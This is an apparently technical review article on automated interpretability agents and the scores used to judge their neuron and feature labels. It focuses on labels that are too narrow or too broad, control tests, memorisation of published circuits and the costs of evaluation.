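SAIA did less well when the dependency ran against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors may limit the hypotheses it generates and introduce confirmation bias. The image generator can cause a similar problem. Prompts for a person wearing a tie almost always produced a man. For a tie detector that depended on the wearer being male, SAIA needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men, presumably because few images showed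 women for comparison.

### Two attributes, both required or either one

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to separating labels that are too broad from labels that are too narrow. They built ten classifiers that each depend on two attributes. Five require both attributes, such as a bench detector that gives a high score only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five require at least one, so a bench detector of this kind also gives a high score to a wooden bench in a city or a metal bench on a beach.

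| Classifier needs | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | Without self-check | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both attributes | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Either attribute | Without self-check | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Suppose the agent concludes that the classifier prefers wooden benches. If a bench must be both wooden and on a beach to score highly, this conclusion is too broad. Most of the ten wooden benches won't be on a beach, so they will score low and the conclusion will fail. If either attribute is enough, the conclusion is too narrow. All ten wooden benches will score highly, and the error can only appear among the benches made of other materials.

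Even then, comparing averages can hide it. Say that a bench with either attribute scores 0.8 and any other bench scores 0.1, and that one of the ten non-wooden benches happens to be on a beach. The non-wooden group then averages

$$\frac{0.8+9\times 0.1}{10}=0.17,$$

which is still far below 0.8. The conclusion passes, even though one image has contradicted it. A better rule would be to look separately at every control that scores highly. Some will be mistakes by the image generator, so the agent should first draw the scene again, and it should widen the label if the high score recurs.

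Li and colleagues attribute SAIA's difficulty with these classifiers to stopping after it finds one attribute. That could explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither attribute. Another explanation, given in their appendix, is that the agent often settled on something that merely accompanies the real attributes. For the bench detector that accepted either wood or a beach, it concluded that the classifier gave higher scores to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so this conclusion may have predicted the scores fairly well. With only five classifiers of each kind, the difference between four successes and one is suggestive at best.

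### Negative controls in SAGE

Han and colleagues' agent SAGE accepts explanations based on positive tests, which can't show that a label is too narrow, but its prompts add some protection. The model must include at least one "negative control" among its first hypotheses. Before writing the final description, it reviews all the evidence and can request more tests. The suggested minimum is two or three tests per hypothesis. After three reviews, SAGE writes its conclusion even if gaps remain.

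The sample controls in the review prompt are near misses, such as "She left for Paris" and "Batteries last for hours", which use "for" in different ways. SAGE's tests follow the same pattern. For a feature related to locks in program code, it tried "He turned the lock on the door" and found no activation. The final description therefore limits the feature to code and excludes everyday uses of "lock".

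In the four cases that Han and colleagues present in detail, SAGE's final description was more specific than Neuronpedia's one-pass label. For instance, SAGE narrowed "Terrestrial, land-based contexts" to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. Some of these corrections are well supported, but the examples show SAGE correcting only labels that were too broad, not ones that were too narrow. Elsewhere in the paper, one final description lists just "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and excludes similarly spelled words such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". That description may be right, or it may just list the words that happened to come up, and only testing more words with similar spellings could settle the question.

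The overall results don't suggest that SAGE's descriptions became much too narrow. Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. Averaged over these twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 for SAGE's. Predictive accuracy, which compares predicted with actual activations on held-out text, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The held-out texts came from the high, middle and low parts of each feature's activation range, so a label that fitted only the strongest examples should have lost accuracy on the rest. Predictive accuracy rose less than generative accuracy, however, so some labels may still be too narrow.

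### What the extra tests cost

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of FeatureExplainer on 26 features with GPT-4o mini:

| | One-pass label | FeatureExplainer, four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Cost per feature | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

They estimate that GPT-5.4, the most expensive model they considered, would cost about $0.12 per feature. SAGE needs more compute, using about 26,500 tokens for a single turn in its default setting. Li and colleagues estimate that a full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes, though most runs finish sooner. These costs are small for a few suspicious neurons, but running SAIA on 100,000 neurons at $3 each would cost $300,000.

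It is also uncertain how much benefit this spending brings. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an agent with Delphi, a standard library for labelling features. The agent scored 82% and Delphi 84%. Human experts who could test their own prompts and alter the features' activations scored 58%. The post describes this as weak evidence that scores have a ceiling, perhaps set by the quality of the features rather than the method of explaining them. If so, an agent could correct some narrow labels without raising its score.

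FeatureExplainer and SAIA already measure the neuron's response to every control, so they could also report how many controls activated it, alongside the average or the F1 score, without extra calls. They would run more tests only when a control activated the neuron and the label might need to be wider.

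## An agent that studies attention heads: whether more experiments help

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that designs its own experiments with a system that receives a fixed set of results and answers once. The two did about equally well. The agent explains attention heads, not neurons, so this is indirect evidence about neuron labelling, but the agent works in a similar way to MAIA, and three of MAIA's developers co-wrote the paper.

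### Attention heads and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, an attention head assigns weights, which add up to one, to that token and the ones before it, and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest set of connected model components that is faithful on a task, meaning that researchers can corrupt everything outside it without changing how the model behaves on that task. In the best-known task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, some heads detect that "John" appears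 twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and "name mover" heads such as 9.9 copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

A head has no single activation, so precision and recall don't carry over directly, but its label can still be too narrow.

### How the agent works

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, with a prompt and four tools. One tool gives the position of each token. Another shows a head's attention weights, and a third, the logit lens, shows which next words the head's output favours. The fourth, activation patching, replaces the head's output with its output on a different sentence and measures how the model's prediction changes. The agent starts with 20 sentences from the task, plus attention and logit-lens results for ten of them.

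At every iteration, the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and proposes new experiments, stating the purpose of each. The run ends when the agent declares a final hypothesis. Like MAIA, it decides when to do that, and the prompt allows it to finish once it thinks its hypothesis "is proved".

The prompt also guards against stopping early. It requires the agent to run patching experiments, try sentences outside the original set, and design tests that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses. The final hypothesis has to fit most of the sentences and address any significant exceptions. On average, the agent made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 iterations per component.

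### About as good as a single answer

Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses, in which human researchers had sorted 8 to 64 components into two to seven groups by function. For the one-shot system, they ran the tools on ten of the 20 sentences, patched in outputs from ten randomly chosen sentences, and gave Claude Opus 4.1 all the results. GPT-5 then matched each system's explanation of a component to one of the published group descriptions, and the explanation counted as correct if the human researchers had put the component in that group.

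Both systems were competitive with the human analyses but didn't consistently match them, and the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system. But the agent's transcripts show that it tested whether its hypotheses generalised. On the IOI task, it tried different verbs, sentences in which both people act, and companies in place of people. Haklay and colleagues conclude that scoring only the final answer hides the value of this process, since the one-shot system can't refine a hypothesis or explore an alternative.

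Alternatively, the extra tests may have changed few conclusions. That would fit the results of refinement loops for features, where revised labels rarely beat the original more often than chance would predict. It also fits the run that Haklay and colleagues present for head 9.9. The agent first hypothesized that the head identifies the recipient of an action and promotes that person's name. Its final label was a "human recipient identification" mechanism, so the main change was the restriction to humans.

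That restriction may have made the label worse. Head 9.9 also belongs to GPT-2 small's published circuit for acronyms, where it helps to complete "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" by copying the "O" of "Officer". A label such as "copies a relevant earlier token into the prediction" would cover both tasks. The agent varied the verbs and the kinds of participants, but in every published example someone still acts towards someone else, so such tests can't show that the head also copies letters. The agent was asked to explain the head's role in IOI sentences, so its label is too narrow only as a description of the head in general.

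The scoring couldn't have detected this narrowness. GPT-5 would probably match "human recipient identification" to the "name mover" description as readily as a broader label. In the task of predicting a year later than a given year, one published group contains only attention heads and the other only layers of neurons, so even a rough explanation should be enough to match a component to the right group. Widening a narrow label therefore does little to raise a system's score.

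Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on published explanations. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, assuming that heads with the same function are interchangeable. They then checked whether the heads each system had grouped together were more interchangeable than the rest. The agent's average score was higher than the one-shot system's on two of five tasks and lower on three, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This makes it less likely that the agent had a large advantage that was missed because of flawed human labels, although the measure scores only the groups, not the labels.

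The one-shot system had results from ten sentences, including causal tests, far more evidence than MAIA had for the underwater label. Extra experiments may add little when the starting evidence is this varied, but the result doesn't suggest that an agent can safely stop after one striking example.

### What happens without the tests

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the tests change an agent's conclusions by removing them from an agent called HYVE. The experiment used 84 small models whose components had known functions, because other researchers had trained each model to carry out a short, known program.

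HYVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and designs a causal test of it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. In the version without tests, the first hypothesis went straight into the final answer.

| Model running HYVE | Task correct, with tests | Task correct, without | Component type correct, with tests | Component type correct, without |
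|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% | 74% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 25% | 24% | 67% | 68% |

Testing helped Claude and Gemini noticeably, but the gains in task accuracy for GPT-5.4 and Qwen are small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that many of their experiments never produced a result. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs and 62% of Qwen's finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude and 80% for Gemini.

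Even a test that runs may not expose the error. One of the small models computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", using a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens. HYVE planned to replace this head's output with its average and see how the model's answer changed. Khan and colleagues rated the plan as only partly sound, because it could show that the head matters but not which tokens it attends to. One of HYVE's final descriptions wrongly claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens, and more tests of this kind would not have corrected it.

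Giving the agent more freedom didn't lead to more testing. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but no fixed procedure. It ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases and relied on observation in 12. In the other four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still described the task correctly as often as HYVE did, in 77% of cases, but its explanations of individual components were worse. The circuits contain only about two components on average, so the examples probably reveal much of the answer.

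### Human labels can rest on too few inputs

Comparing an agent's explanations with published ones assumes that the published ones are right. Tigges and colleagues studied the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 70 generated sentences. According to Haklay and colleagues, Tigges's team described head 2.6 as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern.

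Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. The previous token had the highest attention in only 42% of them. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 34% and 50%.

The label has some basis, since a head that attended at random would pick out the previous token much less often. It may also describe the head well on IOI sentences. But on broader text the head usually attends most to something else, so "previous-token" leaves out much of its behaviour. Like an agent's label, the researchers' label could be too narrow because it rests on a limited set of inputs. GPT-5 might also have marked the agent wrong for describing the head more accurately.

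The labels for a larger group of heads have a similar problem. In the entity tracking task, LLaMA-7B reads a list of objects in boxes and must name the object in one of them. An earlier paper had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the correct object and copy it. Across 500 examples, the share in which a head attended most to the correct object ranged from 2% to 90%, and it was below half for 28 of the 40 heads. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66% of examples. Many of these heads may still help with the task, but the shared label hides large differences between them.

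### When the model already knows the answer

A model may also reach a conclusion early because the answer was in its training data. The agent's prompt names the component it is studying, such as layer 9, head 9, so a model that has memorized the published circuit could simply recall the head's role.

To check for this, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 only the name of the IOI circuit and one example sentence, without experiments or web access. It correctly listed the name movers and several other groups of heads, with only a few errors, such as two extra heads in the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

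This knowledge was hard to spot in the runs. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, although the one-shot system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also made mistakes on heads whose published roles Claude could recall. On entity tracking, Claude didn't recognise the circuit but still guessed a broadly similar algorithm, so an informed guess can score well even when Claude has no memory of the circuit.

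Haklay and colleagues tested how far the answers depended on the experiments by adding noise to the results. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the agent sees the true results, and at $\alpha=1$ it sees only shuffled ones. If Claude were reciting the published roles, noise should hardly affect its accuracy. Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels, but both systems became much less accurate above $\alpha=0.7$, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

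The stable scores at lower levels are hard to interpret, because the true pattern may still be visible. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the recipient's name and divides the rest equally among 14 other tokens, and the shuffle is different for every sentence. At $\alpha=0.7$, the recipient's average weight over many sentences is

$$0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times\tfrac{1}{15}\approx 0.29,$$

compared with about 0.05 for each other token. A model that had never seen the published circuit could still find the pattern by comparing sentences. At $\alpha=0.9$ the gap shrinks to 0.14 against 0.06, which would be much harder to detect in ten sentences.

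The drop at high noise could also occur if Claude gets its hypothesis from memory and keeps it unless the results clearly contradict it. A sharper test would show the agent one head's results under another head's number and check whether its label matches the results or the number. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the two IOI tasks out of their benchmark.

Prior knowledge can lead an agent to conclude too early even when no single example stands out. MAIA's underwater label came from one image, so a few contrasting images could have corrected it. An agent that remembers an answer may settle on it before the first experiment and then run a dozen tests that all agree with it. Requiring a minimum number of tests would do little to prevent this. Hiding the component's number would make a published label harder to recall, though the agent could still guess from the task. Most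 neurons have no well-known published label, so for them the bigger risk is probably that the agent guesses based on what similar networks usually contain.

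## Scores that catch a narrow label, and scores that miss it

Researchers compare labelling methods by scoring their labels. If the score ignores the inputs a label leaves out, an agent that stops too early can score as well as a careful one. The score that Rott Shaham and colleagues used for MAIA has this weakness. Other scores fall when a label is too narrow. A later study that used one of them ranked MAIA below two much simpler methods.

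### MAIA's predictive evaluation

Rott Shaham and colleagues scored labels for 100 neurons in each of three vision models. The labels came from MAIA, from the one-pass model MILAN and, for a quarter of the neurons, from human experts. The scoring has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each of a neuron's three labels and writes seven image prompts that fit it and seven neutral ones, which makes 42 prompts.
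2. A second instance of GPT-4 pairs each label with the seven prompts it most entails and the seven it least entails.
3. An image generator draws the pictures, and the researchers average the neuron's activation over each group of seven.

A good label should have a high average activation on the first group and a low one on the second, but a label that is too narrow can score better than a correct one. Suppose the invented round-object neuron has an activation of 13 on red balls underwater, 10 on other round objects and 0 on everything else. If GPT-4 pairs "red ball underwater" with seven pictures of red balls underwater, that label averages 13. If it pairs "round objects" with clocks, plates and wheels, that label averages 10. "Round objects" could at best tie, if GPT-4 happened to pair it with the same red balls.

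The neutral pictures offer some protection, because the 42 prompts also include the clocks, which don't fit the narrow label. Each clock among that label's seven neutral pictures would raise their average by about 1.4. The narrow label would fall behind only if at least three clocks were included, but GPT-4 is more likely to pick a field of flowers as the opposite of a red ball underwater. If none of the three labels were broad, the prompts might not include any clocks. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly compares labelling procedures and is informative only if those procedures lead to relevant prompts.

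These are the average activations on matching and neutral images:

| Vision model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

On matching images, MAIA scored higher than MILAN on all three models and close to the experts on two. But some of the DINO averages don't match the paper's figures for each layer. Averaging those figures, weighted by the number of neurons, gives about −0.22 for MAIA's neutral images instead of the reported 0.54, and about 2.75 for the experts' matching images instead of 1.97, so the experts' lead on DINO may be larger than the table shows.

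Most of MAIA's advantage comes from late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, its matching images averaged 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN. In the first block, its matching images averaged 0.78 and its neutral images 0.69, so its labels predicted almost nothing. The experts did worse there, averaging 0.46 on matching images and 0.64 on neutral ones.

### Synthetic neurons with known answers

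Nobody knows the correct label for most real neurons, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons. Each combines an object detector with a tool that outlines the detected object, and the neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that a chosen concept is in the image. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

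The either-or neurons make it possible to measure the error in a label that is too narrow. The paper's example is a neuron for "trains OR instruments". On a test set with equal numbers of both, the label "trains" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The predictive evaluation would not detect the error, because all seven pictures of trains would activate the neuron.

The researchers instead used a forced-choice test. Ten crowd workers saw the correct label and two descriptions from different methods, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time, and MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time, which is close to a tie. The experts labelled only about 21 synthetic neurons, so the 53% figure is based on roughly 210 judgements, and sampling error alone could move it by about seven points either way. The paper's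 stated margin of 0.1 points seems far too small.

A forced choice between two descriptions shows which is closer to the correct label, but the chosen description can still be too narrow. In the paper's sample question, the correct label is "tail" and the descriptions are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Any judge would pick the first, although a neuron for tails should also respond to a lizard's smooth tail.

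The published results pool all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA named only one of two concepts. Counting this would be simple, since the appendix lists the concepts for two dozen either-or neurons. The count might still understate how often MAIA makes this mistake on real neurons, which can be harder to label. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention neurons that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern found in both flower petals and bicycle tyres. Their detector can't imitate these neurons, and an agent could easily label one "bicycle wheels".

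### What agents missed in FIND

An earlier benchmark, FIND, had already tested agents on known answers. Schwettmann and colleagues generated over 2,000 functions for it, including the synthetic concept neurons from the road transport example. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that failure rate is a poor guide to current agents, but the mistakes are still instructive.

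Some FIND functions behave differently on a small part of their inputs. One gives the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". The agents could miss such exceptions and so describe the functions too broadly. Another 60 functions respond to either of two concepts, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports", so a description that names only one is too narrow. Schwettmann and colleagues think the agents were limited mainly by how widely they searched. They tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids.

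FIND's three-way multiple-choice scoring was lenient towards both errors. Only two of each description's ten tests covered the exception, so a description that left out South America could still pass the other eight. If half the tests for a two-concept function came from each concept, a description of only one concept would pass its five tests and about a third of the rest by guessing, for a score of 0.67. In the paper's examples, a description fails only if it scores below 0.33.

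On functions that manipulate text, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on these tests, but its code reproduced the function exactly in only 23% of cases. Some of that gap may come from coding mistakes. Schwettmann and colleagues also say the tests penalise vague or slightly wrong descriptions less heavily.

### Removing half of a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks on the scores themselves. Both start with a neuron's correct label and a list of the inputs that fit that label.

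- The missing-labels test marks a random half of the fitting inputs as not fitting, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A sound score should fall both times. The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They applied this standard to real neurons from vision and language models and to idealised neurons that match their labels perfectly.

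Only five of 18 scores clearly passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either) and the area under the precision-recall curve. For some common scores, the table gives the share of real neurons on which each score fell.

| Score | Half the label removed | Label doubled | Result |
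|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes both |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes both |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | misses narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | misses narrow labels |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | misses broad labels |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | misses broad labels |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | misses broad labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | misses both |

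AUC is the chance that the label ranks a random activating input above a random non-activating one. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on inputs that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues classify MAIA's predictive evaluation as a variant of the mean activation difference.

When a score misses a narrow label, it is usually because activations are rare. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. The correct label has a mean difference of exactly 1. If a label covers only half of the activating inputs, the average activation is still 1 inside the label and only 0.0005 outside it, so the mean difference barely changes. Recall, however, falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67.

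Correlation avoids this problem because it takes account of how many inputs the label covers. For a label that fits a share $p(h)$ of inputs and a neuron whose activations have standard deviation $\sigma$, the definitions give

$$\text{correlation}=\text{mean difference}\times\frac{\sqrt{p(h)\,(1-p(h))}}{\sigma}.$$

The square root shrinks as a rare label becomes narrower. The effect is easy to see with the two labels for the invented neuron, using the set of 1,000 images from earlier and the activations of 13, 10 and 0:

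| Label | Mean difference | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red ball underwater" | 12.0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| "round objects" | 7.5 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The narrow label scores much better than the broader one on mean difference. Their accuracy is nearly the same, because both labels are correct on hundreds of images that neither fit the label nor activate the neuron.

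Researchers who test labels on generated images can't simply switch to correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that these researchers know an image generated from the label fits it, but usually treat every other image as not fitting, even though some do. A score that falls when a label misses inputs would penalise the label for these errors in the data. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did, and combining the two into F1.

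Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score picked out the correct label for neurons with known functions, mainly in the output layer. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, while the mean difference got 0.70. Precision got 0.80, close to F1 at 0.81, even though precision can't detect a narrow label. This may be because most of the wrong labels in the test named something unrelated, which precision can detect. So a score can do well on such a test and still favour a narrow label like "red ball underwater".

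### Sampling the whole activation range

Recall falls when a label is too narrow, but only if it is measured on varied enough inputs. Many researchers show raters a neuron's top exemplars and ask whether the label fits. This measures recall at the top of the activation range, where incidental details are most common. In the earlier example, 50% of the images of round objects with activations above 16 showed water, but only 2% of all the active ones did. Those percentages would be the recall of the label "round objects underwater" on each set of images.

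Adding random inputs doesn't solve the problem. The OpenAI team scored its labels on five texts with top activations and five random ones. As in the crosscoder check, random inputs seldom activate the neuron, so the sample will usually contain no moderate activations.

The missing-labels test makes this kind of sampling look safer than it is. The test removes inputs from the label at random, so about half of the top exemplars stop fitting the label and the score falls, but a label an agent wrote to fit the top exemplars would still fit all of them.

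Huang and colleagues show why the same sampling also misses labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share $q$ of texts contain "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is

$$1-(1-q)^5\approx 5q.$$

For $q$ of one in 10,000, that is 0.05%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of the inputs it describes would not activate the neuron. Among the 300 labels they examined, all with high scores on OpenAI's test, the correlation between that score and F1 was −0.1. The narrow range of scores partly explains the low correlation, but within this group a higher score still did not indicate a better label.

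### A fairer test, with MAIA included

Measuring correlation over a whole dataset is expensive because people have to judge whether the label fits each image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking one label against all the images in ImageNet's validation set, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. They found two ways to reduce this cost.

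They first chose more carefully which images to show. If a label fits one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 contains no fitting image 91% of the time, and then the correlation can't be estimated at all. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to make a rough guess at which images fit. They then sampled image $x$ with probability

$$q(x)\propto\left|\,\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)+0.001\,\right|,$$

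where $\bar a(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c(x)$ is SigLIP's guess, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This favours images that activate the neuron strongly and seem to fit the label. To correct for the uneven sampling, they gave each image a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. This technique, called importance sampling, needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

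They also pooled the ratings with Bayes' rule. In a trial, raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which would create more false matches than true ones for a rare concept. Suppose two raters both say that a label fits an image, and the prior probability is 1%. The pooled probability is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.87^2}{0.01\times 0.87^2+0.99\times 0.13^2}\approx 0.31,$$

whereas a simple average of the two ratings would be 1. If the raters disagree, the probability stays at 1%, while the average would be 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried SigLIP's guess as the prior for each image, and this version needed about five times fewer ratings than other ways of pooling them.

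Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. Five labelling methods each labelled the same 100 neurons from each of two vision models, giving 1,000 labels. Two raters judged 90 images for each label.

MAIA was one of the five methods, running on GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4V. The model columns below use the 1% prior, and the last column averages across both models and both priors.

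| Method | How it labels a neuron | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | picks one concept that best fits activations across the whole range | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches the neuron to a concept with CLIP | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | runs experiments | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | picks a class name from the dataset | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
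| Describe-and-Dissect | has language models describe top exemplars | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

MAIA came last on ResNet-50 and third on ViT-B-16. The bottom three are too close overall to rank with confidence, but Linear Explanations has a clear lead. Its use of SigLIP may have helped, because SigLIP also guided the choice of images. Linear Explanations still came first when the raters' answers were pooled without SigLIP's predictions.

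Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models did poorly partly because they focus on high activations and produce "overly specific explanations", and partly because they label some neurons well and others badly. They don't separate the two causes, and a low correlation can also come from a label that is too broad or wrong. The results are consistent with the underwater case being part of a wider pattern, but they don't show how often MAIA's labels are too narrow.

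Even the best method's correlations were low, and one reason may be that a single concept leaves out part of what many neurons respond to. In an automated version of the test, a variant of Linear Explanations could combine several concepts. On ResNet-50, its correlation rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MAIA. The raters weren't experts, so they may have judged simple labels more reliably than detailed ones. Oikarinen and colleagues also think methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because these features tend to have a single meaning and top exemplars describe them better.

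### When the strongest activations are enough

Some researchers doubt that a label should cover weak activations at all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that features become less specific as their activation weakens. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge seems to activate weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers expect very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful", so they aren't too worried when a label doesn't fit them.

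If they are right, counting every activation above zero, as Huang and colleagues do, will make some good labels look too narrow. "Golden Gate Bridge" is probably more useful than "San Francisco landmarks" if the other landmarks barely activate the feature. But the study also suggests that the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations. Looking only at the highest activations can't settle which explanation is correct.

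The argument from noise is much weaker for moderate activations. A wall clock that reaches 9 on the invented neuron, whose highest recorded activation is 12, is clearly part of what the neuron responds to. Correlation is a reasonable compromise, because leaving out an input with an activation of 1 lowers a label's score far less than leaving out one with an activation of 9.

Some users may also want only the strongest activations. The task in MAIA's prompt is to find the concepts that maximally activate a neuron, and its predictive evaluation gives higher scores to labels that identify them. For someone who wants to generate images that activate the neuron strongly, "red ball underwater" is the better label. It doesn't work for someone who wants to know when the neuron will be active, such as an auditor looking for a harmful feature. A label like "activates most for red balls underwater"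 would at least make clear that it describes only the strongest activations.

### Labels that are too broad

A score that rewarded only recall would push agents towards the opposite error, labels that are too broad. "Objects" has a recall of 1 for the invented neuron but is almost useless as a label. Such labels are also common in practice. In Huang and colleagues' sample, on average over a third of the inputs that fitted a label failed to activate the neuron. One neuron labelled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" activated on "themselves" but not on "herself", and it also activated in a sentence about twisting a doorknob. A broader label could cover the doorknob sentence, but it would still fit "herself" and would probably fit more words that don't activate the neuron.

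According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), labels based only on top exemplars are often too broad or misleading. In its example, a vision neuron responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. The paper proposes also showing the labelling model similar images that don't activate the neuron. If a cat on a sofa didn't activate it, for example, that would show that "cat" is the wrong label.

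This can also make labels too narrow. With the extra images, the candidate labels in the example include both "carton" and "cat in carton". Both labels are consistent with the cat on a sofa and with every exemplar that shows a cat in a carton. Only an empty carton that activates the neuron would show that "cat in carton" is too narrow, so images that don't activate the neuron can't show this.

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people diagnose bad labels. It collects explanations of each feature from three language models, scores them in three ways, and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. But agreement is weak evidence that a label isn't too narrow. If all three models are given the same top exemplars, they may all include the same incidental detail in their explanations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can reflect shared biases.

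Similarly, none of their five categories covers a label with an unnecessary condition. If every example a reviewer saw happened to be underwater, "red ball underwater" would count as "Well-Explained". Two of the categories are for labels that omit something the activating examples share, such as a word ending or a topic, but those labels are usually too broad.
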